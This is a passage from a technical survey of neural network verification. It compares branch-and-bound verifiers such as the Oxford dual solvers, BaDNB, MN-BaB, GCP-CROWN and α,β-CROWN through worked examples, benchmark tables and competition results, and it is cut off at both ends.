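with a and b between 0 and 4. It is −8 when p and q are both 0, −6 when both are ½, and −4 when both are 1. At that last setting all the variables cancel, so the expression equals −4 for every input.

Each step takes longer than a step for the triangle relaxation. In a convolutional layer, the subset I differs at each position, so the filter's weights change as it moves across the image. Standard GPU routines are written for a fixed filter, so the group had to write its own.

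### Saddle Point

Active Set needs more memory and more time per step as it adds constraints. The later journal version introduces a second solver, Saddle Point, whose memory use stays constant. The multipliers affect the bound only through a few sums for each neuron, so Saddle Point stores the sums instead of the multipliers.

The solver updates its variables with a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which the group's proximal solver also used. Each step moves towards a corner where at most one of a ReLU's upper-limit constraints, the most violated one, has a non-zero multiplier. The solver therefore computes one new term per ReLU instead of exponentially many.

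Frank–Wolfe needs a bounded set, so Saddle Point limits the total size of each ReLU's multipliers. If the limit is too low, it excludes the best multipliers and the bound is looser, though still valid. De Palma and colleagues base the limits on the initial multipliers, because searching for ideal limits could require several complete runs.

### When the tighter bounds paid off

De Palma and colleagues first tested the bounds without branching, on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with the Wide design, at ε = 5/255. As in the tests of Lagrangian decomposition, the results measure only how tight the bounds are. They compared their solvers with Gurobi, which they gave one Anderson constraint per ReLU.

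Active Set ran for 600 steps, only 100 of which used the new constraints, and gave better average bounds than Gurobi in about a twentieth of the time. It also beat Gurobi when both ran on four CPU cores, so the GPU accounts for only part of the advantage. Saddle Point was rarely worthwhile for short runs, but in long runs, starting it from Active Set's multipliers gave tighter average bounds than continuing with Active Set for the same time.

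They then put the solvers into branch-and-bound with BaBSR's branching rule and ran them on 100 properties for each network in Lu and Kumar's benchmark. The table gives average times, with one-hour timeouts in brackets. "Switching" means the verifier uses the triangle bound for subproblems expected to be easy.

| Lower bound | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, same kind of dual solver | 827 s (19%) | 534 s (12%) | 253 s (4%) |
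| Gurobi, one Anderson constraint per ReLU, switching | 949 s (15%) | 762 s (6%) | 800 s (2%) |
| Active Set, 100 steps | 422 s (7%) | 170 s (3%) | 227 s (2%) |
| Active Set, 100 steps, switching | 415 s (7%) | 163 s (3%) | 200 s (2%) |
| Active Set, 600 steps, switching | 360 s (6%) | 181 s (3%) | 148 s (1%) |
| Active Set, 1,650 steps, switching | 463 s (6%) | 286 s (3%) | 251 s (1%) |
| Saddle Point, 1,000 steps, switching | 382 s (7%) | 417 s (7%) | 541 s (7%) |

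On Base, 100 steps of Active Set took almost four times as long per subproblem as the triangle bound, but the search needed only a seventh as many subproblems. On Deep, the time per subproblem rose by about the same factor, but the number of subproblems fell only to a quarter, so Active Set saved little time. Using 600 steps helped on Base and Deep but not on Wide, and 1,650 steps were slower than 600 on all three.

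The switching rule estimates the size of the remaining tree. Suppose a subproblem's bound is 3 below zero and each split has been raising the bound by about 0.5. The estimate is then six more levels of splits, or 127 nodes in a full tree. If the tighter bound is 1 higher, four levels should be enough, or 31 nodes. The verifier therefore switches to the tighter bound if computing it takes less than about four times as long as computing the looser one.

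This benchmark favours tight relaxations because all its properties are true and hard for a verifier that uses the triangle relaxation. On easy properties, where a few splits and loose bounds are enough, computing tighter bounds only slows the verifier down.

### Constraints on several ReLUs

Another way past the barrier is to relax several ReLUs in a layer together, which gives constraints such as a + b ≤ 4 in the running example. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) introduces MN-BaB, a verifier that gives each such constraint a multiplier and includes it in a backward pass on the GPU. The constraints come from PRIMA, an earlier incomplete verifier from the same group at ETH Zurich.

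MN-BaB also uses the multipliers to choose splits. A large multiplier means that a constraint strongly affects the bound, so MN-BaB scores each ReLU by its weight in such constraints. It then divides the score by the estimated computation needed after the split. This favors ReLUs in late layers, because splitting them leaves the intermediate bounds of earlier layers unchanged.

The main tests used residual networks, which have shortcut connections between layers. The table gives the percentage of 100 CIFAR-10 images that each verifier proved robust at ε = 1/255, with the percentage on which attacks failed as an upper limit.

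| Network | Survived attack | ERAN | β-CROWN | MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet6-A | 75 | 45 | 52 | 55 |
| ResNet6-B (more strongly regularised) | 71 | 66 | 67 | 67 |
| ResNet8-A | 70 | 11 | 18 | 23 |

The paper's headline gain of 28% is the relative increase from 18 to 23 pictures on ResNet8-A. On ResNet6-A, Ferrari and colleagues also added the parts of MN-BaB one at a time. With BaBSR's branching rule, the multi-neuron constraints raised the number of proofs from 42 to 47, and the new branching rule with its cost adjustment raised it to 55. The constraints reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but bounding each one took much longer.

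MN-BaB's added complexity did not help on smaller networks. On a small MNIST network, it proved 71.0% of images robust, while ERAN, which also uses PRIMA's constraints, proved 73.2%. ERAN's total included every image on which attacks had failed.

### Cutting planes from an integer-programming solver

Anderson and colleagues' constraints link neighbouring layers, and MN-BaB's link ReLUs within a layer. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) allows any linear inequality over the inputs, outputs and δ variables of ReLUs in any layers. Its method, GCP-CROWN, extends β-CROWN, which already gave multipliers to the constraints that ReLU splits create. Zhang and colleagues point out that other bounding methods, including the Oxford decomposition, could use such cuts.

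GCP-CROWN grew out of the surprising observation that general integer-programming solvers could quickly prove some properties on which the leading GPU verifiers timed out, sometimes without branching at all. The solvers' advantage came from their cuts. GCP-CROWN therefore runs the commercial solver CPLEX on the CPU with branching turned off, so that it only generates cuts. Meanwhile, the GPU runs branch-and-bound and adds each new cut as it arrives. CPLEX derives the cuts for the whole problem, so they are valid in every subproblem.

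When there are too many subproblems to process together, GCP-CROWN starts with those that have the highest lower bounds, which reverses the Oxford order. It leaves the hardest subproblems for later because the cuts improve over time.

The 2020 competition's version of Lu and Kumar's benchmark gives a comparison with the Oxford solvers, again with one-hour timeouts in brackets:

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
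|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition (proximal) with BaBSR | 808 s (20%) | 506 s (10%) | 266 s (4%) |
| Active Set with BaBSR | 382 s (7%) | 166 s (3%) | 190 s (2%) |
| Gurobi with tight intermediate bounds | 336 s (3%) | 204 s (0%) | 77 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |
| GCP-CROWN | 4.1 s (0%) | 3.0 s (0%) | 3.9 s (0%) |

Many of these times come from earlier papers, so the hardware differs. The averages also depend heavily on a few timeouts. On Base, three of them contribute 108 seconds to β-CROWN's 118-second average, so it averaged about ten seconds on the properties it solved. The cuts mattered most for the few properties that β-CROWN could not finish, each of which took GCP-CROWN at most a few minutes.

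On the harder oval21 set, where at most 27 of the 30 properties are true, GCP-CROWN proved 23 according to the paper's table (the text gives 22). The best entrants in the 2021 competition had proved 11, and MN-BaB proved 10. Gurobi with tight intermediate bounds proved 15, which is further evidence that Gurobi's cuts help. On seven other image classifiers, the share of images GCP-CROWN proved robust was 1.5 to 6 percentage points higher than β-CROWN's, but GCP-CROWN took longer on average on five of the seven.

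### Selective tightening

BICCOS, the later method by Zhou and colleagues, generates cuts without an integer-programming solver, but only after some branching. Other recent work aims for tight bounds before the first split. For example, *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) compares the triangle relaxation with an alternative, the absolute-split relaxation.

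*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* reduces the computation needed for joint constraints by applying them to only a few neurons. It selects these with existing branching rules, which are designed to identify neurons whose individual relaxations are too loose. The verifier includes the selected neurons in joint constraints instead of splitting them, and keeps adjustable one-neuron bounds for the rest of the network. Added to Marabou, the method solved 49% more robustness problems than the standard version and reduced running time by 17%. The tests used fully connected MNIST classifiers, so it is unclear how much the method would help on the convolutional networks that GPU verifiers were designed for.

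## BaDNB and the OVAL verifier

By 2021, the Oxford group had GPU solvers that computed bounds much faster than Gurobi, but it still ran them inside BaBSR, whose other parts dated from a time when every subproblem needed a slow linear program. De Palma and colleagues redesigned those parts in their 2021 paper on Lagrangian decomposition and named the complete verifier Branch and Dual Network Bound, or BaDNB. On Deep, one of the three networks in Lu and Kumar's CIFAR-10 benchmark, the redesign cut the average time from 207 seconds to 10.5. The group released its code as OVAL-BaB and shared third place in the 2021 verification competition.

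### Filtered smart branching

BaBSR chooses a ReLU from estimates alone. The dual solvers make many passes through the network for each subproblem, so a few extra single-pass bounds add little to the total time. BaDNB uses those extra bounds to test a shortlist of splits:

1. One backward pass gives every ambiguous ReLU two scores.
2. The highest-scoring ReLU on each score goes on the shortlist, which gives at most two candidates per layer.
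3. For each candidate, the verifier computes a fast lower bound for both the "on" and the "off" half, taking the better of the Wong–Kolter and CROWN bounds.
4. It splits the ReLU whose worse half has the highest bound.

De Palma and colleagues call this filtered smart branching. The Base network has three hidden layers, so choosing a ReLU to split requires at most 12 fast bounds, compared with up to 6,344 for strong branching over all its ReLUs. Step 4 is the rule BaBSB used in 2017 to choose which input to cut.

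One of the two scores is T, the amount by which a ReLU's triangle lowers the bound. The other is a modified version of BaBSR's score. BaBSR predicts how much the bound would rise if the ReLU were off and if it were on, then uses the smaller change. The modified score replaces a maximum in the formula with a minimum. De Palma and colleagues explain that this balances the search tree by favouring splits that improve both halves over those that improve only one.

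The printed formula does the opposite because its terms are the two predicted changes with their signs reversed, so the replacement makes it use the larger change instead of the smaller one. The preference for balance comes from step 4, which scores each candidate by the worse of its two halves.

The version of the running example with a bias of 2 in â shows both effects. The whole problem has a bound of −8.

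| Split on | Predicted change, off | Predicted change, on | BaBSR's score | New score | T | Fast bound, worse half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | −8 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −7 |

Using the new score alone, BaDNB would choose a, which leaves the "on" half no better than the original problem. But b has the higher T, so both ReLUs reach the shortlist, and BaDNB then chooses b because its computed bounds are better.

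To test the rule, De Palma and colleagues varied only the branching, using the proximal solver and the properties from their solver tests. They retrained Lu and Kumar's GNN for the new solver. The table gives average times, with the average number of subproblems in brackets.

| Branching rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 823 s (146,700) | 524 s (67,496) | 234 s (15,443) |
| Modified score alone | 704 s (125,989) | 300 s (38,477) | 256 s (13,573) |
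| GNN | 634 s (92,904) | 275 s (25,337) | 88 s (3,959) |
| Filtered smart branching | 546 s (85,434) | 247 s (20,324) | 32 s (1,702) |

The modified score reduced the number of subproblems on every network, even though it ranks ReLUs by the larger change. One possible reason is that the larger change is never negative, so the new formula cannot turn a predicted decrease into a high score, as BaBSR's absolute value can. On Deep, however, verification took longer with the modified score than with BaBSR's because the modified score tended to choose ReLUs in early layers, which meant recomputing more intermediate bounds after each split.

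Testing the shortlist helped much more, especially on Deep, where filtered smart branching was seven times as fast as BaBSR. It also beat the GNN on all three networks, though by only 10% to 14% on Base and Wide. The larger margin on Deep is partly due to a single timeout, which accounts for 36 of the GNN's 88 seconds. The GNN also ran without its online learning, which had helped modestly in Lu and Kumar's tests. The results therefore support De Palma and colleagues' description of the two rules as competitive better than they support a clear win for filtered smart branching.

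### Intermediate bounds and solver steps

Fixing a ReLU can change the limits on every ReLU in later layers. On Base, a split in the first layer affects up to 1,124 later ReLUs, so updating both limits of each takes up to 2,248 bound computations for each half. BaBSR made these updates after every split and used loose bounds to keep the amount of computation manageable.

BaDNB instead computes the intermediate bounds once for the whole problem, using the better of the Wong–Kolter and CROWN bounds for each layer, and reuses them throughout the search. This works for ReLU splits but not for input splits, which depend on rebuilding the triangle relaxations.

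The verifier must also decide how long to run the solver on each subproblem. More steps give a tighter bound, but each additional step helps less. Splits also tend to help less further down the tree, so at some depth the time is better spent on bounding. BaDNB moves to a larger number of steps when:

average gain from a split < (gain from more steps) × (current time / longer time)

Suppose doubling the number of steps raises the bound by 0.4 and takes twice as long. The right-hand side is then 0.2, so BaDNB doubles the steps once recent splits have raised the bound by less than 0.2 on average. It measures the gain from more steps on one sample subproblem, the first it reaches at depth four. The average on the left-hand side gives more weight to recent splits and uses the subproblem with the lowest bound in the current batch.

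The next table shows the effect of adding these changes one at a time, starting from BaBSR with the proximal solver. It gives average times, with timeouts in brackets.

| Version | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with the proximal solver | 809 s (20%) | 499 s (10%) | 207 s (3%) |
| Filtered smart branching added | 527 s (11%) | 246 s (6%) | 31 s (0%) |
| CROWN added to the intermediate bounds | 385 s (7%) | 248 s (6%) | 18 s (0%) |
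| Intermediate bounds computed only once | 329 s (7%) | 230 s (6%) | 11.4 s (0%) |
| Adjustable number of steps (BaDNB) | 309 s (7%) | 166 s (4%) | 10.5 s (0%) |

Branching made the largest difference on all three networks. CROWN's tighter intermediate bounds helped on Base and Deep but not on Wide, although De Palma and colleagues report that the bounds reduced time on all three.

Computing the intermediate bounds only once increased the number of subproblems but reduced the total time. On Base, the number of subproblems rose by 71%, from about 57,000 to 97,000, while the time per subproblem fell by half. On Wide, the number nearly tripled, and the total time fell by only 7%. The method seems to suit deep networks best, because they have more later layers whose bounds would otherwise need updating.

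The adjustable number of steps mattered mainly on Wide, where it cut the average time from 230 seconds to 166, or by 28%. De Palma and colleagues call this a 40% reduction, but 40% is roughly the increase in speed.

### Counterexamples and batches

BaBSR looks for counterexamples by running the real network on the input that minimizes the linear program. BaDNB usually stops its solver before it finds that minimum, so it runs the network on the last input the solver used. This takes one forward pass and can work well even when the bound is loose. In the running example, the multipliers (½, ½) give a bound of −6 and lead the solver to an input with x₁ = 2. The real output there is −4, the true minimum, for any permitted x₂.

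To keep the GPU busy, BaDNB processes between 100 and 1,600 subproblems at a time, depending on the experiment. It takes those with the lowest bounds, chooses how to split each one in two, and then bounds all the resulting subproblems together. The versions that update intermediate bounds also process every neuron of a layer in parallel, performing up to 45,000 bound computations at once. These computations ran on a single Nvidia Titan Xp.

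### The speed-up of up to 50 times

De Palma and colleagues state that BaDNB cut average verification times "by factors up to 50", but they do not say for which network or against which verifier. The closest match in their results is the comparison with ERAN on the Deep network.

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaDNB | 309 s (7%) | 166 s (4%) | 10.5 s (0%) |
| ERAN | 806 s (5%) | 632 s (9%) | 546 s (0%) |
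| BaBSR with Gurobi | 1,352 s (25%) | 1,237 s (17%) | 783 s (7%) |
| Integer programming with Gurobi | 2,582 s (57%) | 1,703 s (38%) | 1,831 s (25%) |

BaDNB was 52 times as fast as ERAN on Deep, but only 3.8 times as fast on Wide and 2.6 times as fast on Base, where ERAN timed out on slightly fewer properties. On Deep, BaDNB was 75 and 174 times as fast as the two Gurobi methods.

The hardware differed too. ERAN's times came from the 2020 competition, where it ran on 14 processor cores, and Gurobi used six. The comparison with BaBSR's proximal version is a better test of the new design, because both ran on the same kind of GPU. BaDNB was 2.6 times as fast on Base, 3 times on Wide and 20 times on Deep.

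A second set of problems used two larger CIFAR-10 networks trained with COLT, which combines adversarial examples with convex relaxations. A verifier had to prove robustness against all nine wrong labels, with ε at 2/255 for the first network and 8/255 for the second. (The first network has 49,411 ReLUs and the second has 16,643. The paper swaps these figures, as the layer sizes show.) The comparison added nnenum and VeriNet, the two best verifiers on these problems in 2020.

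| Verifier | Time limit | ε = 2/255, solved of 82 | ε = 8/255, solved of 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaDNB | 1 hour | 78 | 48 |
| BaBSR with the proximal solver | 1 hour | 64 | 37 |
| BaBSR with Gurobi | 1 hour | 61 | 36 |
| Integer programming with Gurobi | 1 hour | 61 | 35 |
| VeriNet | 5 minutes | 63 | 37 |
| ERAN | 5 minutes | 59 | 33 |
| nnenum | 5 minutes | 58 | 34 |

BaDNB solved many more problems than the other methods with the same time limit. The comparison with the last three rows is less fair, because those verifiers had a twelfth of the time. De Palma and colleagues also count each of those verifiers' timeouts as a full hour in the averages. On the first network, VeriNet's 19 unsolved problems contribute 834 seconds to its average of 846. VeriNet averaged about 15 seconds on the problems it solved and BaDNB about 37, though BaDNB's figure includes harder problems. The overall averages,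 211 seconds for BaDNB and 846 for VeriNet, therefore do not show that BaDNB was typically four times as fast.

### The OVAL-BaB code

The group's public code, OVAL-BaB, includes more than the version of BaDNB in the paper. According to OVAL's documentation, a user can choose among these bounding methods:

- **Fast bounds:** interval arithmetic, the Wong–Kolter bound and CROWN
- **Triangle relaxation:** Gurobi, the 2018 dual, the Lagrangian decomposition solvers and β-CROWN
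- **Anderson and colleagues' tighter relaxation:** Gurobi with cutting planes, Active Set and Saddle Point

Each method can bound either the hidden units or the output, and a user can combine a fast method for easy subproblems with a tighter one for hard ones. The three branching rules are cutting the longest edge of the input region, BaBSR's score, and filtered smart branching. A separate module searches for counterexamples with the gradient-sign attack MI-FGSM. The group adapted the attack to minimise the output of any network in canonical form, so it can also search for violations of properties other than robustness.

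The verifier accepts a network as a file in the common ONNX format or as a list of PyTorch layers, and reads its settings from a configuration file. It can also run as an incomplete verifier, which computes bounds without branching. The code does not include the group's GNNs for branching and attacks.

OVAL-BaB is designed for networks in which linear or convolutional layers alternate with ReLUs and each layer passes its output only to the next. Residual networks do not fit this pattern because they have shortcuts that skip layers. The installation instructions still specify Python 3.7, which stopped receiving security updates in June 2023, and the competition scripts are for 2021. New users may therefore have to update some of the software before running it, and may prefer a more recent verifier for other network designs.

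### The competitions of 2020 and 2021

The group entered the first VNN-COMP in 2020, when the competition had no winner. SAIL (2020), a research group at Imperial College London that also took part, described it as friendly and said its main purpose was to share benchmarks and agree on standards. Eight teams entered. Before the pandemic, 18 had intended to, including an Oxford and DeepMind team listed as "Branch-and-Bound", according to *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*.

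Each team ran its own verifier on its own hardware. *First three years of the international verification of neural networks competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that the machines had between 4 and 40 processors and between 16 and 756 GB of memory, so the times were not comparable. The same problem limits BaDNB's comparison with the 2020 results for ERAN, nnenum and VeriNet.

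In 2021, the organisers ran all the tools themselves on cloud machines of equal cost. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) describe the scoring in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*. A correct answer earned 10 points, or 1 if a simple attack could find the counterexample, and a wrong answer lost 100. The fastest tool on a problem earned 2 extra points, and the second fastest earned 1. The organisers then converted each tool's total on a benchmark to a percentage of the best tool's total, and added the percentages for eight benchmarks.

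Alessandro De Palma, Florian Jaeckle and M. Pawan Kumar entered OVAL-BaB. They kept filtered smart branching but replaced the Lagrangian decomposition solver with β-CROWN, a method from the competing α,β-CROWN team, and used Active Set for harder subproblems. For networks with few inputs, the verifier could split inputs instead of ReLUs.

| Benchmark | Task | OVAL's score | OVAL's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
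| oval21 | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 100% | 1 |
| verivital | MNIST with pooling layers | 98.6% | 2 |
| marabou-cifar10 | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 97.8% | 3 |
| acasxu | aircraft collision avoidance | 93.9% | 4 |
| mnistfc | MNIST, fully connected | 87.6% | 4 |
| nn4sys | database indexing | 67.1% | 4 |
| eran | MNIST, ReLU and sigmoid | 36.9% | 5 |
| cifar10_resnet | CIFAR-10, residual | 0% | did not enter |

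α,β-CROWN came first of 12 teams with about 779 points, and VeriNet came second with just over 700. OVAL and ERAN shared third place because their order depended on how the organisers corrected for start-up time. With one correction for each tool, OVAL had 582.0 points and ERAN 581.1. When ERAN received separate corrections for its processor and GPU modes, its score rose to 643.4 and OVAL's was 581.8. Another uncertainty was how to judge conflicting answers, since tools did not yet have to produce their counterexamples.

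OVAL lost most of its points on networks it could not handle. It did not enter the residual benchmark, where ERAN scored 80.6%. It supported only ReLU and pooling layers, but half of the eran benchmark used a sigmoid network. OVAL solved 21 problems on that benchmark, while α,β-CROWN solved 61. On nn4sys, whose networks are very large but mostly zeros, OVAL solved 60 and α,β-CROWN solved 75. Brix and colleagues observe that adding up benchmark percentages favours tools that support every benchmark. This scoring was reasonable for a competition meant to encourage general tools, but it makes the overall ranking a poor measure of how well OVAL searched.

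The results on ReLU networks were closer. OVAL solved 185 of the 186 aircraft problems, as many as any other tool, and lost points there only because others were faster. On an unscored benchmark that included the two COLT networks, it came first because it was most often among the fastest, although α,β-CROWN solved three more problems. In their scoring, Bak and colleagues recorded no wrong answers for OVAL and at least one for each of five other tools.

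### The oval21 benchmark

OVAL's win on its own benchmark also came from speed. It and α,β-CROWN each solved 14 of the 30 problems, with 12 proofs and two counterexamples, but OVAL was the fastest or tied for fastest on 11. (The later paper on GCP-CROWN credits the best entrants with 11 proofs, one fewer than the official results.)

The oval21 benchmark reuses the Base, Wide and Deep designs but has a new way of choosing ε. Lu and Kumar had adjusted ε according to how long BaBSR took, which tied the difficulty to one verifier. The OVAL group instead searched for the largest ε at which a standard attack failed, and then for the smallest ε at which bounds from the triangle relaxation failed to prove robustness. It set ε two thirds of the way from the smaller value to the larger.

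For example, suppose the relaxation first fails at ε = 0.01 and the attack still fails at 0.04. The benchmark then uses 0.03. At that value, the relaxation cannot prove robustness without branching and the attack finds no counterexample, so a verifier has to search. Because the benchmark deliberately leaves out the easy cases, it is a poor guide to how often a verifier succeeds on ordinary pictures.

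OVAL did not enter the 2022 competition, but its members continued to use the verifier in research on training.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

A network can be robust but too hard to verify because its many ambiguous ReLUs make the relaxation loose. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), by De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, introduced IBP-R, a training method intended to reduce this problem. IBP-R trains the network on adversarial examples from a larger region than the one that will be verified. It also penalizes the gap between the network and its relaxation, which it estimates using interval arithmetic.

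The researchers use branch-and-bound only after training, to count how many test images they can prove robust. Running it on every image during training would take far too long. A strong verifier is still useful when training uses weak bounds, because it can prove properties that those bounds cannot. The same paper introduces UPB, a branching rule that reuses values from the β-CROWN bound. UPB needs less computation than earlier rules that test candidate splits, and it chooses splits of similar quality.

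*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2024), by De Palma, Bunel and others, takes a simpler approach. It mixes the result of an attack with the interval bound, using a weight α between 0 and 1. In the running example, the task is to keep y + 5 positive. An attack finds a margin of 1, while interval arithmetic gives −3. One version of the method trains on the mixed margin:

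(1 − α) · 1 + α · (−3)

With α = ¼, this is 0. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary adversarial training, and setting it to 1 trains only on the interval bound. A larger α generally makes the network easier to verify but reduces its accuracy on unchanged pictures. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues found that these simple mixtures could match or beat more complicated training methods. They also found that the mixture closest to the true worst-case loss did not always produce the best network. A developer therefore has to choose α by testing the trained networks with a verifier.

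## α,β-CROWN and later GPU verifiers

α,β-CROWN is a GPU verifier that won every VNN-COMP from 2021 to 2025, according to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues in *Clip-and-Verify*. Its developers, now mostly at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, took the branch-and-bound framework and two branching rules from the Oxford papers. Their bounding method came from a different line of work, which began in 2018 with an incomplete verifier named CROWN. It replaced the Oxford dual solvers, even in Oxford's own competition entry.

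### CROWN and optimised slopes

CROWN bounds the output in one backward pass, as Wong and Kolter's method does. Both methods bound each ambiguous ReLU from above by the slanted side of the triangle and from below by a line αx̂, where x̂ is the ReLU's input and α is between 0 and 1. Wong and Kolter set α to u/(u − l), whereas CROWN minimises the area between the lines by setting α to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise.

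A network with one ReLU shows the effect of α. Let y = ReLU(x) − 2x, with x between −1 and 1. The true minimum is −1, at x = 1. Replacing ReLU(x) with its lower line αx gives y ≥ (α − 2)x, so the lower bound on y is α − 2. This bound is −2 when α = 0 and −1 when α = 1.

CROWN's rule for choosing slopes can produce a looser bound when the input range shrinks. If x ranges from −1 to 1.1, the rule picks slope 1 and the bound is −1.1. If the range shrinks to −1 to 0.9, the rule picks slope 0 and the bound falls to −1.8. Davis and colleagues give this as their reason for leaving one part of their lookahead method out of α,β-CROWN. In Marabou, they use the bounds from trial splits to fix other ReLUs as on or off.

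Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, replaced the rule with a search. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a GPU can raise the bound by gradient ascent on all the slopes at once. This method became known as α-CROWN. (The paper's printed formula minimises the lower bound over α, where it should maximise it.)

With fixed intermediate bounds, the best slopes give the same result as a linear program over the triangle relaxation. α-CROWN can do better because its intermediate bounds also depend on the slopes. Suppose a and b both equal max(x, 0), with x between −2 and 2, and a third ReLU c receives a − b + 0.5. The output is y = −c, which is always −0.5.

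| Slope of the lower lines | Limits on c's input | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then a linear program for the output | −1.5 to 2.5 | −1.875 |
| ½, found by gradient ascent | −0.5 to 1.5 | −1.5 |

The linear program treats −1.5 and 2.5 as constants because making them variables would make the problem nonlinear. A verifier that also solved linear programs for the intermediate bounds, as the Oxford group's 2018 versions did, would still find −0.5 and 1.5 too, but α-CROWN gets bounds of this quality without solving thousands of linear programs.

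Xu and colleagues then put α-CROWN into branch-and-bound, with 200 to 400 subproblems in each batch. After a split, their verifier replaced the chosen ReLU with a straight line but did not enforce the sign that the split assumed for its input. It therefore could not detect when two splits contradicted each other, and they proved that such a search can split every ReLU without reaching an answer. To make the search complete, they called a linear-programming solver once the list of unproved subproblems passed 12,000.

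### Multipliers for split constraints

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for that solver by giving each split a nonnegative multiplier, β. The backward pass adds βx̂ to the output for a ReLU fixed as off and subtracts it for one fixed as on. Neither change can increase the output where the split condition holds, so the result is still a lower bound.

In the one-ReLU network, the off branch has y = −2x and the constraint x ≤ 0. If the verifier ignores the constraint, the minimum over x between −1 and 1 is −2. With the multiplier, the bound is the minimum of (β − 2)x, which is −|β − 2|:

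| β | Bound in the off branch |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 |

The bound of 0 at β = 2 is exact. In the "on" branch, y = −x, and β = 0 already gives the exact minimum of −1.

In such a small network, the verifier could cut the range of x at 0. This usually isn't possible when a ReLU combines several inputs. For example, if two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, the constraint x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 removes half of the input square without changing the range of either input. Unlike plain CROWN, β-CROWN can use such a constraint. But the multipliers do not always help. In the running example with two ReLUs, β = 0 is optimal at all five nodes.

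The multipliers also help the verifier detect contradictory splits. Suppose one ReLU receives x and another receives x + 1, and a subproblem has the first on and the second off, which requires x ≥ 0 and x ≤ −1. If both multipliers equal β, the added terms are −βx + β(x + 1), which sum to β for every x. The bound therefore rises without limit as β grows, and the verifier drops the subproblem once the bound passes zero.

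Wang and colleagues prove that the best α and β give the optimum of the linear program with its split constraints, provided the intermediate bounds are fixed. They also prove that branch-and-bound with β-CROWN is complete. β-CROWN adds only one term after each ReLU layer to existing CROWN code. In their experiments, they optimise α and β with 20 steps of Adam.

### The same split in the Oxford dual

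Oxford's Lagrangian decomposition handles a split without a new multiplier. It already has two copies of each ReLU's input, one "computed" by the previous layer and one "used" by the ReLU, and it penalizes the difference between them with the term ρ · (used − computed). A split that fixes the ReLU as off restricts the used copy to values of 0 or below.

For the off branch of the one-ReLU network, with −2x attached to the computed copy, the bound is the sum of two minima:

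- (−2 − ρ) · computed, with the computed copy between −1 and 1
- ρ · used, with the used copy between −1 and 0

When ρ = 0, the sum is −2. When ρ = −2, the first term vanishes and the second has a minimum of 0, so the bound is 0, as with β = 2. If the used copy could go up to 1, the second term's minimum would be −2. The narrower interval therefore has the same effect on the bound as β, with ρ = −β.

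Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the Oxford formulation has the same power as the linear program once it converges, but object that it typically needs hundreds of steps and cannot easily optimise the intermediate bounds along with the final one. β-CROWN can optimise them together, but this advantage is smaller in practice than in theory. Wang and colleagues found recomputing intermediate bounds for every subproblem too slow, so β-CROWN optimises them once at the start and afterwards updates only those of the ReLUs it splits. BaDNB had a similar policy, but its initial bounds were looser because it did not optimise the slopes.

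BaDNB gave the earlier Oxford verifier a new branching rule, a new treatment of intermediate bounds, and an adjustable number of solver steps. Wang and colleagues, however, write that it changed only the branching rule.

### What α,β-CROWN took from Oxford

| Part | Oxford work | What the α,β-CROWN team did |
|---|---|---|
| Branch-and-bound framework | 2017 paper and 2020 extension | took it and cited both papers |
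| Batches of subproblems on a GPU | Lagrangian decomposition, 2020 | developed its own version at about the same time |
| BaBSR | 2020 journal paper | took it and adapted it to score many subproblems together |
| Filtered smart branching | BaDNB, 2021 | took it as a second branching option |
| Intermediate bounds computed once | dual solvers, 2021 | reached the same conclusion and cited Oxford for it |
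| Lower bounds | Lagrangian decomposition and Active Set | used its own method instead |
| CIFAR-10 test problems | Lu and Kumar's benchmark | reused them |

The branch-and-bound framework was the most general idea the α,β-CROWN team borrowed from OVAL. The team's competition descriptions still cite the 2017 paper for branch-and-bound, and Davis and colleagues credit the 2020 version with the unified view of the field.

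The origin of batching is less clear. Xu and colleagues describe the Oxford decomposition as concurrent work, and their batches build on an earlier program for computing CROWN bounds on GPUs. Wang and colleagues later cited both that program and Oxford's Active Set paper for batching.

Of the OVAL group's specific algorithms, filtered smart branching has lasted longest. The BaDNB paper appeared in April 2021, a month after the first version of *Beta-CROWN*, and Wang and colleagues added the branching rule to a later version of their paper. Five years later, Davis and colleagues still call it the state-of-the-art rule in α,β-CROWN and treat it as the simplest case of their lookahead method, with one level of trial splits instead of two.

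### β-CROWN against the Oxford solvers

Xu and colleagues' verifier, α-CROWN, was only slightly ahead of Oxford's proximal solver on most of Lu and Kumar's benchmark when both used BaBSR. On hard Base properties, α-CROWN averaged 634 seconds and the proximal solver 628. α-CROWN took 375 seconds on Wide and 82 on Deep, compared with 511 and 230 for the proximal solver.

β-CROWN had a much clearer lead. Wang and colleagues tested it on 100 properties per network with a one-hour limit. The table gives average times, with timeouts in brackets.

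| Bounds and branching rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford proximal solver, BaBSR | 808 s (20%) | 506 s (10%) | 266 s (4%) |
| α-CROWN, BaBSR | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
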